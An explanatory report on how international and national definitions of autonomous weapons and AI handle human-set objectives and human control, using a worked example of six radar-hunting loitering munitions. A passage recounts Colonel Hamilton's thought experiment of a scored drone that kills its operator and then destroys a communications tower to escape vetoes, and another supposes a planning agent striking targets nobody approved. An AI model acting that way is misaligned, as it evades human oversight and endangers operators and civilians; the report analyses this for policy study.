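# Human-Set Objectives and Meaningful Human Control in Definitions of Autonomous and AI-Enabled Weapons

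## What a definition of an autonomous weapon has to settle

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that strikes targets without a person choosing each one. Sea mines have worked this way for more than a century, and many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Newer weapons can operate over a wider area. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

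States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Diplomats usually call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). There is still no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The latest conference, in November 2026, ended with a promise of further talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and reported that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions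 Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on that order, says people routinely mix up terms that mean different things.

Much of the disagreement concerns which parts of an attack a person must settle, and how long beforehand.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in a strike the kill chain. Armed forces divide it in various ways, but six steps cover most versions. A person or machine must first find an object that may be worth attacking, then identify it, for example as a military radar rather than an airport's. The third step is to select it from among the possible targets, and the fourth is to decide that the attack should go ahead, which includes judging that it would be lawful. The fifth is to engage the target, which means applying force, and the last is to assess the damage so that the commander knows whether to strike again.

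*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), begins with the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found the ship and chosen to sink it, so the torpedo automated only the end of the engagement.

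In long-range air combat, the machine does more. A computer finds and identifies the other aircraft from radar data, and the pilot does not see it, even in a picture. The pilot still chooses which aircraft to attack and fires a missile that homes in by itself. Air-defence systems such as the American Aegis and Patriot have modes that carry out the whole sequence up to the strike, against incoming threats that meet criteria people programmed beforehand.

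Loitering munitions do the same offensively and over a wide area. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* describes them as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over targets, detect them and explode into them. Some leave the choice of target to an operator, but the Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern for enemy radars and dives into one that fits its parameters. The launch crew knows what kind of target the Harpy will hit but not which one. Because the munition destroys itself, other sensors have to assess the result.

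Two of the six steps cause most of the difficulty in drafting a definition, and one of them is selection. The United States defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, Roff (2016) asked what "select" means here. Roff put the question more sharply to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, asking whether it is "detect" or "select". Many sensors can select targets if that only means picking an object out of the background. If it means deciding what to attack, a commander who orders strikes on any radar in a valley has arguably done part of the selecting already.

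A definition also has to settle who or what makes the decision to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, rejects the common description of a weapon "deciding" to fire. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. On this view, a Harpy crew decides to attack just as a rifleman does, though it decides earlier and with less information.

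### Automatic, automated, autonomous, and the human in the loop

Scharre and Horowitz describe how people commonly use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" for machines of increasing complexity. An automatic device responds to its surroundings in a simple mechanical way, like a toaster or a tripwire. An automated one follows more complex rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from their code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk. No clear lines separate the three, as CNAS (2015) told the Geneva talks that April, and people disagree about where a given machine belongs.

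A weapon's complexity is a poor guide to how much it worries governments. Landmines are very simple, yet the ICRC counts those that a victim sets off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because no person chooses the victim. The Pentagon's directive does not cover mines.

The "loop" is a separate matter that concerns a person's role while the machine runs. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues without waiting, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

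These labels mean little until someone names the task. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both have humans out of the loop, but only the mine is alarming. For the task of choosing and attacking particular targets, they classify guided missiles as having a human in the loop, air-defence systems as having a human on the loop, and the Harpy as having a human out of the loop. A human on the loop may still have little control, because air defences work so fast that the crew may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, though it can shut the system down before the next one.

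The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on how it is used. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly fly a whole mission unaided. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. A definition therefore has to settle whether to class weapons by what they can do or by how armed forces use them.

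### Four things a person can fix in advance

A commander who does not approve each strike can still decide much about the attack before launch. The broadest decision is the mission, which is the result the attack should bring about. A human-set objective may specify only a mission, such as "Destroy the air-defence radars". A weapon cannot act on that objective until someone has translated it into terms its sensors can measure.

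That work produces the target profile. The ICRC's examples include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. Engineers may have written the profile long before the commander who uses it took up the post. The profile can also fit the mission badly. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a collection of exercises from the UN's disarmament research institute, includes a scenario in which a mobile missile launcher and its radar move between residential blocks. The unit transmits in short bursts and imitates civilian communications, and there may be decoys. Even though the mission is clear, a profile built on radio signals might match the wrong thing or miss the real target.

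A definition also has to settle the area and time within which the weapon may strike. A target profile that is safe to use for ten minutes over open sea may be reckless to use for a day over a port. The ICRC argues that the larger the area and the longer the operation, the more likely it is that something will change after activation and undermine the judgements made beforehand.

The individual target comes last, for example a particular radar on a particular hill. A crew that fires an ordinary guided missile has already chosen this target, but the user of an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC uses the term, has not, and probably won't know what will trigger the strike or exactly when and where it will happen.

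In practice the four overlap. Some air-to-air missiles carry no data about the particular aircraft they are meant to hit. The pilot fires so that only the intended aircraft is in view when the missile's seeker switches on, so the narrow area and short time of the search specify the target. If the same seeker could search for an hour over a hundred kilometres, the missile would attack whatever it found. Scharre and Horowitz use this difference to separate guided munitions from loitering ones. The test is sensible, but the difference is one of degree, and nothing in the engineering determines how wide a search must be before a person is choosing a kind of target rather than a particular one.

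### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, whatever weapon delivers it. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar qualifies by its nature, and a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to move soldiers qualifies by its use, but only while the army is using it.

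Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee, so the actual toll does not settle whether the attack was proportionate. The advantage may depend on a larger operation. If a force sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the force may weigh each strike in light of the whole attack.

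Precautions are practical duties that go with the other two rules. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must do what they can to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

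All this is harder for someone who does not know what the weapon will hit. The ICRC holds that, when activating the weapon, the user must judge every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Not everyone reads the law that way, and the ICRC acknowledges divergent views on what counts as a single attack and when an attack begins. Lawyers can therefore dispute whether six strikes by one group of weapons are six attacks or one. Persi Paoli and colleagues trace many such differences to disputes over interpretation that predate autonomous weapons.

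### What a definition is for

The three rules bind an attacker whether or not anyone calls the weapon autonomous. A definition is needed for other purposes, and each calls for different wording.

A definition may fix the scope of a rule, such as a treaty ban. The wording then has to make clear whether the rule covers a given weapon, even to a government reluctant to accept the answer. Roff criticised two fellow contributors to a debate for wanting regulation without defining precisely what they would regulate. A definition that is too broad or too narrow can have serious consequences. By 2015 at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that can fire under human supervision, and few of them would sign a ban on those systems. Scharre and Horowitz concluded that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. The ICRC's definition does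 cover many existing weapons, including air defences and mines. This is workable because the ICRC would prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

A definition can also trigger an approval procedure. At the Pentagon, senior officials must approve autonomous weapons within the directive's scope before development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary weapons review. A definition that is too broad adds some meetings and delay, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in an urgent military need. One that is too narrow lets a risky weapon through with less scrutiny. The drafters can therefore start with a broad definition and list exceptions, and they can change the text without other countries' agreement. Outsiders sometimes mistake such a trigger for a prohibition. The Congressional Research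 Service has had to point out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not forbid the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Or the wording may state a political position. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. Others demand "meaningful human control", which means roughly that people should understand and influence each use of force well enough to answer for it. Loose wording helps here because governments that would disagree about details can support the same phrase, but it becomes a problem when a lawyer has to apply the phrase to a particular missile. Precise wording can also serve a political purpose, since a state can oppose autonomous weapons without giving anything up if its definition is so strict that no existing weapon meets it.

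### An example: six munitions and the radars

An invented case makes it easier to compare the definitions. A commander releases six loitering munitions over a 10 km by 10 km area of land. The objective is "destroy air-defence radars". The munitions search the area for 40 minutes, using a target profile that describes the signals of the enemy's air-defence radars. When a munition detects a matching signal, it dives at the source and explodes, without anyone approving the individual strike.

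The commander has set the mission, the profile, an area of 100 square kilometres and a period of 40 minutes, but has not chosen any individual target. At launch, nobody on the commander's side knows how many radars are in the area, where they are, or which of them will transmit, so there could be anywhere from zero to six strikes.

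## Human-defined objectives and human-like tasks in official definitions of AI

In the radar example, the commander gave the munitions an objective, and US law defines artificial intelligence partly in terms of "human-defined objectives." Other official documents define AI as machines doing tasks that would otherwise take human intelligence. Both kinds of definition cover AI in general, and neither is meant to classify weapons by how much control people have over them. Lawmakers reuse these definitions in rules on weapons, where a reader may think "human-defined" guarantees human control.

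### Definitions built on objectives

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, agreed on its first definition of an AI system in 2019. The definition, reproduced in the OECD's *What is AI?*, covered machine-based systems that could, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that influenced "real or virtual environments".

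Congress used almost the same words in a 2020 act on AI research, now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The statute again refers to "a given set of human-defined objectives". It then describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, turning their perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and using the models "to formulate options for information or action".

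The radar munitions would probably fit the definition. Their receivers pick up signals, their software compares the signals with the target profile, and a match leads to a strike. But a program that only marked radars on an officer's screen would fit equally well, because the definition covers recommendations as well as decisions.

This definition has spread within the US government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted it, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, uses it. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on autonomous weapons, incorporates it by reference.

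### Definitions built on human-like tasks

The United States took a different approach in its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of non-binding guidelines launched in 2023. The Declaration describes AI as machines' ability to do "tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", and its examples include recognising patterns and making predictions. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the guidelines, as Vergun reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), an article for the Pentagon's news service.

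The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, similarly describes AI as machines performing "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially when they learn how to do so from data. The ministry considered a definition from British investment law, "technology designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and found it clearer but less useful in practice. Its earlier policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), had referred to "human or biological intelligence".

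An official can apply this kind of definition without knowing who set a goal or how the software works. Such definitions are also very broad. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the Declaration's "military AI capabilities" include payroll and promotion systems as well as weapons. Both advise the US military, and Steene helped develop the Declaration.

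Defining AI by human-like tasks is difficult partly because people change their minds about what takes intelligence. The OECD notes that the public no longer thinks of optical character recognition as AI, although it uses textbook AI methods. Recognising a radar from its pulses can be skilled work for a trained operator, but a munition can do some of it with a simple table of frequencies. Whether such a munition contains AI is arguable, though it is plainly autonomous in the ICRC's sense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Harrigan offered in June, would add a higher standard by defining artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "match or exceed human expert performance" in many domains.

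The British ministry describes an autonomous system as "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". Such a system can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, and its individual actions may be unpredictable even if its overall activity is predictable. Because this description already includes a human-set goal, the presence of one is not evidence that a person controls the system. The ministry addresses control separately, by requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout the life of the AI. It also quotes NATO's definition of autonomy, which mentions a system's goals without specifying who sets them.

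### The mixed definition in section 238(g)

Section 238(g) of the US defence authorization act for 2019 combines the two approaches. It offers five alternatives, which Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) sets out:

1. a system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience and improves with data;
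2. a system that solves tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action";
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that "achieves goals" by perceiving, planning, deciding and acting.

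*A.I. go by many names* (Dahlke, 2024) distinguishes "humanistic" definitions, which measure machines against human intelligence, from "rationalistic" ones, which concern thinking and acting rationally. Section 238(g) contains both kinds. Its clause on rational systems mentions goals but does not specify whose they are. The only clause that mentions oversight lists its absence as a characteristic of AI, so the radar munitions might qualify as AI because nobody supervises them.

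Congress did not treat this definition as final, since the same section told the Secretary of Defense to produce one by August 2019. That November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported that no official US government definition existed yet. The Office of Management and Budget still relied on section 238(g) in its April 2025 memo to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025). Civilian agencies thus use a definition from a defence act, though the memo does not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system. The Senate's weapons bill takes its definition from a law on civilian research.

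### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

In 2023 the OECD's members replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives" in their definition of AI. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the members wanted to account for the advances of the previous five years and make definitions around the world more consistent.

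The OECD's account of objectives explains why the old wording had become too narrow. A developer may write an objective directly into a system, such as a score for a game-playing program to maximise. An objective may also be implicit in rules. For example, a designer may make a driving system stop at red lights in order to avoid accidents, without stating that aim in the system. Objectives may also be implicit in training data, as when a language model learns to imitate human writing, and in that case the engineers may not know what objectives the data contain. Some systems also learn their objectives gradually from users' feedback.

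Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* also discusses a case in which people write general principles that other AI models apply to guide a model's development. Principles are more abstract than objectives, and Aspen Digital thinks the new wording seems to allow for this.

The OECD holds that a system's objectives always trace back to the person who began its development, even if the system later develops sub-objectives or sets objectives for other systems. It deliberately left liability out of its definition because, in its view, responsibility ultimately rests with humans.

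A law that keeps "human-defined" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, software that learned its objective from data might not be AI, and a weapon that set its own goals would fall outside any rule limited to AI. That would be an odd result for a law meant to restrict such weapons. On a looser reading, a system counts if it *can* act on human-defined objectives, whatever else it does. The looser reading fits the US statute better, because the statute includes the word "can", but it means that "human-defined" excludes very few systems. The phrase also doesn't specify which human has to define the objective. It could be the commander, the engineer who wrote the target profile, or someone who chose the training data years earlier.

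### From a commander's intent to a classifier

In the radar example, different people set the objective in stages. Suppose the commander wants friendly aircraft to be able to cross the area safely, and engineers have trained the munitions' software on recorded radar signals.

| Stage | In the example | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Friendly aircraft can cross the area safely | The commander |
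| Mission order | Destroy air-defence radars in this area during these 40 minutes | The commander and staff |
| Target profile | The frequencies and pulse patterns of known enemy radars | Intelligence analysts and weapons engineers |
| Trained classifier | A score for each signal, and a threshold above which the munition attacks | Software developers and the people who collect and label recordings |

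The reason for the order can end before the munitions stop searching. If the aircraft finish crossing after ten minutes, an officer who knows the commander's intent may see no point in further strikes, but the munitions will keep searching for another thirty minutes.

The target profile also leaves out whether a radar belongs to the enemy. A receiver cannot measure this, so engineers build the profile from the signals of radar models that the enemy is known to operate. If a neutral country's forces nearby use the same model, their radar will match as well. The profile describes only the radar and not its surroundings, so the munition cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from an identical one beside a clinic, although that difference could decide whether an attack is proportionate.

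The classifier then adds errors that nobody chose. In training, its literal objective is to match the labels on the recordings, which is not quite the same as finding radars. If most of the enemy recordings came from one receiver, the classifier may learn that receiver's quirks. To address a related problem, the UK Ministry of Defence requires staff buying a civilian robotic or autonomous system that contains AI to identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for, and to test for any drop in performance.

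Even a good classifier needs a threshold, and the order does not mention the trade-off in choosing one. Suppose the area contains 4 air-defence radars and 200 other transmitters. The classifier recognises 95% of the radars and wrongly accepts 1% of the other transmitters. On average it will match 3.8 radars and 2 other transmitters, so about a third of its matches will be wrong. With a stricter threshold, it might recognise 80% of the radars and wrongly accept 0.1% of the other transmitters. It would then match 3.2 radars and 0.2 other transmitters on average, so only about 6% of its matches would be wrong, but more radars would survive to threaten the aircraft. The choice shifts risk between the pilots and the people near the other transmitters, and a software developer may have made it without considering either group.

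### What a human-set objective establishes

People set the objective at every stage of this example. This has some value, because somebody wanted the radars destroyed and can explain why, so investigators know where to begin if the attack goes wrong.

A human-set objective need not be specific. "Win the battle" is as much a human-set objective as "destroy the radar on that hill", though it leaves almost every decision to the machine. The Political Declaration treats specificity as a separate requirement, under which military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". Steene and Jenks comment that the less well defined the use, the greater the chance of unintended outcomes.

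A person can also set a precise objective without foreseeing its consequences. In the radar example, the developers may know the classifier's error rates but not where the munitions will fly, while the commander knows the area but perhaps not the error rates. Even if everyone did their job properly, there may be no one who knows both. The Declaration tries to reduce this problem by asking states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limitations.

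Setting an objective also does not give anyone the ability to stop the attack. If the radio link fails after launch, the objective is still human-set, but the commander cannot withdraw it. The Declaration again covers this in a separate measure, which calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Such a safeguard can work without a person. Steene and Jenks mention automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react much faster than human controllers.

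If the OECD is right that every objective traces back to a person, then every weapon passes the test of a human-set objective, and the test cannot distinguish one weapon from another. This is true even if the test is only meant to exclude machines with purposes of their own, because on the OECD's view there are none. A useful test would have to require more than a human source, for example an objective specific enough to identify the targets.

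### Objectives learned from data

Suppose developers train targeting software on thousands of past decisions by experienced officers, who mostly approved strikes near roads because patrols could confirm those targets more easily. The software may learn to favour targets near roads, where there are also likely to be more civilians. The purpose still has a human source, because people chose to imitate the officers, but nobody chose the preference for roads and perhaps nobody knows about it.

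If the software keeps learning in the field, earlier tests may no longer be valid. The OECD notes that developers would then need assurances about every future version, with any data it might receive, which is much harder than checking a fixed system. The Political Declaration sets a more modest standard, under which states should use processes such as monitoring to make sure that continued learning has not degraded critical safety features.

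### Sub-goals that a planning agent chooses

Now suppose that a planning agent (software that works out its own steps towards a goal) directs the six munitions, and the radars stay silent. The agent might send one munition ahead as bait to make the radars transmit, or attack the power station that supplies them. Either step would serve the objective, though the commander did not order it.

Using a munition as bait changes only how the attack proceeds. Striking the power station adds a target, which may also supply a hospital and needs its own legal assessment. It would be misleading to call both sub-goals human-set just because a person set the overall goal. It matters more whether the sub-goal leads to an attack on something the commander had not agreed to attack. Engineers could rule out the power station by limiting strikes to objects that match the target profile, and still leave the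 agent free to choose its tactics.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that attacked its operator. The Air Force had run no such simulation, and Hamilton later said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The story illustrates a problem with objectives, but it is not evidence of how real drones behave.

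In the story, the drone earns points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and an operator can veto its strikes. The drone loses points with each veto, so it kills the operator. When the trainers start to penalise it for that killing, it destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

In a hypothetical case with 20 sites worth 10 points each, where the operator vetoes a quarter of the strikes, the drone can earn 150 points with the operator in place and 200 without. Killing the operator raises its score as long as the penalty for doing so is below 50 points. A penalty of 100 removes that incentive, but the drone can still gain 50 points by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty.

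People set all of the drone's objectives in this scenario, so it would fit the US statutory definition of AI throughout, but those objectives gave it no incentive to obey the operator's veto. One remedy is to award the drone points only for strikes that the operator has approved, which puts a human in the loop rather than on it. Silencing the operator would then earn no points, although the drone could still gain points by misleading the operator into approving more strikes.

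The story also assumes a very capable drone, which must connect the operator and the tower with its score and be able to find and attack both. The six radar munitions could not do this, since they can only search for matching signals and dive at the source.

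## Definitions that require a machine to set or change its own objectives

The six radar munitions only do what people built them to do: compare signals with a stored profile and dive at a match. Several governments would therefore not call them autonomous. Britain, France, China and Russia have each reserved the term, or the class of weapons they would ban, for machines that meet stricter criteria. Britain required that the machine understand an order, and France requires that it rewrite the rules of a mission. China requires five features together, and Russia requires the absence of an operator. In 2015, Dutch advisers instead used a definition that covers machines much like these munitions.

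### Understanding an order

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2), a 2017 doctrine publication from the UK Ministry of Defence, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following "a predefined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and uses that understanding, along with what it perceives around it, to bring about a desired state. It can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still oversee it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

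Under the British Ministry of Defence's definition, a person rather than the autonomous machine sets the purpose, much as a commander gives intent to a junior officer, and the machine works out how to act on it. The threshold is high because the machine must understand that intent. The ministry wrote that no fully autonomous weapon existed, that none was likely to for many years, and that Britain had no intention of developing one. It regarded the weapons then in service as automated, whatever their manufacturers called them, reasoning that a person always sets the parameters of any automatic mode. These weapons included Phalanx, a defensive gun from the 1980s that can fire at incoming missiles by itself.

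Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, a commentary by a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, noted that the ministry had acknowledged the difference between its definition and those of other states. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called Britain "out of step" and asked the government to bring its wording into line with other countries'. The government replied that it had no plans to change it. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain the committee's complaint by noting that Britain's partners focused on whether a human intervenes, while Britain focused on what the system can understand.

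The ministry later withdrew the doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), whose web page names *UK Air Power* as the replacement. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts then advised a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, that any future definition should leave out "higher-level intent", because the requirement might be unattainable and departed from many other states' usage. The committee's report of December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in February 2024, leaving Britain with no replacement for a definition that critics had thought too narrow. The ministry's 2024 directive on AI still describes autonomous systems in general but no longer mentions understanding.

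### Rewriting the rules

In 2019 France told the Geneva meeting that "LAWS" should mean systems able to define or alter the framework of their own mission without human validation, and to use lethal force without any human control. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, incorporated this into two definitions in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021).

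The committee defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one "programmed to be capable of changing its own rules of operation", particularly its rules for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for its use. Such a system can also compute decisions to act without human commanders assessing the situation.

A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) can carry out the same critical tasks, including identifying and engaging targets, but commanders first assess the situation and then assign those tasks within limits of time and space. Its safeguards or design must also prevent failures and misuse, and keep commanders from giving up their duties to assess and report. The committee agreed with France's decision to renounce LAWS but wanted France to remain free to use PALWS.

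The committee calls simpler weapons, which fall below both categories, merely automated. Its examples are a sea mine that detects a warship and the proximity fuze on an air-to-air missile, each of which has one main sensor and one main reaction.

The committee wrote that the human beings behind the software define the rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". It did not believe that machines give themselves rules in the philosophical sense. A LAWS is therefore a weapon that somebody has deliberately allowed to exceed its limits, which makes accidents hard to classify. For example, the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story left its mission by finding a loophole in its scoring, but nobody had programmed it to be able to do this.

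The boundary can also be unclear for weapons that work as intended. The committee accepted that overriding the specifications might occasionally give a commander a welcome advantage. It concluded that the distinction could not depend on proper use alone and also required certification and technical safeguards. It did not rule out machine learning during a mission, asking only that the conditions for it be clearly specified.

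A French parliamentary report of July 2020 set a lower threshold, defining LAWS as weapons "capable of choosing and engaging a target on their own without human intervention" in a changing environment. Taken literally, this definition would include the radar munitions and the Israeli Harpy. Yet the same report held that LAWS did not exist, so it must have used "choosing" or "changing environment" in a stricter sense than the words require.

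### Five features at once

China proposed five characteristics of LAWS in 2018. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them with small changes, now as the basic characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

1. lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload;
2. autonomy, meaning that people neither intervene in the task nor control it at any point;
3. no way to terminate the operation once it has started;
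4. indiscriminate killing, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
5. evolution, meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, as they had prohibited blinding lasers. It would permit "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, comply with the law of armed conflict and can be suspended by people at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons.

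According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's record of the talks, China presented the features as a package. That makes the prohibition easy to escape, because an engineer could exempt a weapon by adding an off switch or limiting it to one kind of target. The fourth feature narrows the prohibition most, because a weapon that kills regardless of its targets would already violate the rule of distinction. The fifth depends on whose expectations count, since a developer may foresee a change that would surprise the crew. China itself asked for more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution. Canada questioned the first feature because an emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal weapons.

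China's People's Liberation Army used a much broader definition in 2011. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, it described an autonomous weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition does not require the weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

### No operator and no ordnance

Russia's definition depends less on what happens inside the machine. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance means munitions, such as bombs and missiles.

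The exclusion already appeared in a paper by Russia (2018), which quoted its defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon system as unmanned equipment "that is not a munition". That definition was otherwise oddly broad, since it included equipment under an operator's remote control. The paper also argued that no true LAWS were yet operating and that existing highly automated systems should not count as LAWS.

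Russia also objected to defining these weapons only by their ability to identify targets and give the command to strike. It argued that humans set those functions through algorithms, so people are still involved in advanced systems. Neither this argument nor the OECD's view that every objective traces back to a person can be used to distinguish one weapon from another.

Russia's definition of LAWS does not require the weapon to set its own objective either. In its 2024 submission, Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns the mission, and wants an operator or a higher-level control system to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. An operator who is only able to intervene presumably does not count as "involved", but Russia does not explain where involvement begins.

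### Targets that match predefined criteria

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch advisory bodies on international affairs (AIV) and international law (CAVV), gives the definition that contrasts most sharply with these. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that "without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria" after people decide to deploy it, on the understanding that they cannot stop the attack once it has begun. The Netherlands brought this wording to the Geneva talks in 2017.

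Under this definition, a human-set description of the target is part of what makes a weapon autonomous, whereas the British doctrine excluded Phalanx from the category because humans set its parameters. The advisers agreed with Russia that people remain behind the machine, and they explained this with two loops. The weapon alone completes the narrow loop, which contains only the selection and engagement of individual targets. People play the decisive part in the wider loop, which includes setting objectives, choosing a weapon, planning the attack and considering civilians. The definitive decision to use force comes earlier, when someone activates the weapon rather than when it fires.

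The advisers therefore concluded that a commander must know beforehand how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors and whether its parameters allow attacks on false targets. If the weapon does not suit the situation, the commander should not use it, and can be held accountable for using it anyway.

The last part of the definition is less convincing because it limits the definition to weapons that people cannot stop. This excludes the Goalkeeper, a Dutch ship's gun that selects its own targets under supervision. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can therefore depend on a radio link, even one the crew would never have time to use.

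### The six munitions under each definition

The radar example did not specify whether the commander could recall the munitions, and their classification depends on this under some of these definitions. The table assumes that the munitions have a fixed target profile and do not learn in flight.

| Definition | Without a recall link | With a recall link |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 | Automated | Automated |
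| France, 2021 | Partially autonomous, if other safeguards suffice | Partially autonomous |
| China, 2022 | Neither unacceptable nor acceptable | Probably acceptable |
| Russia, 2024 | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Netherlands, 2015 | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

Under the British definition, the munitions are automated because they follow set rules and understand nothing about the air campaign. They fit this category imperfectly, because the commander can predict that they will strike things that emit signals like those of enemy radars, but not which ones. The ministry described an *autonomous* system as one whose overall activity is predictable but whose individual actions are not.

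Under the French definition, these weapons cannot be LAWS because they cannot change the profile, the area or the 40 minutes. It is less certain that they reach the middle category, because they cannot be recalled and their other safeguards might not satisfy the committee. A critic could also compare them to the sea mine, because both have one main sensor and one main reaction, though these weapons search a wide area rather than waiting for a target.

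Without a recall link, the munitions have at least two of China's five features, a lethal payload and no means of termination. They arguably have a third, because nobody intervenes between launch and impact. They do not attack indiscriminately or learn, so China's proposed ban would not cover them. But China requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which is not possible with these munitions. They therefore belong to neither class, and China offered no rule for weapons in between.

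Russia's definition excludes ordnance, so it does not cover this case. It might apply if the commander instead sent six reusable drones that each dropped a bomb on a matching radar and flew home. Those drones would not be munitions, although they would pose much the same risk to people near the radar.

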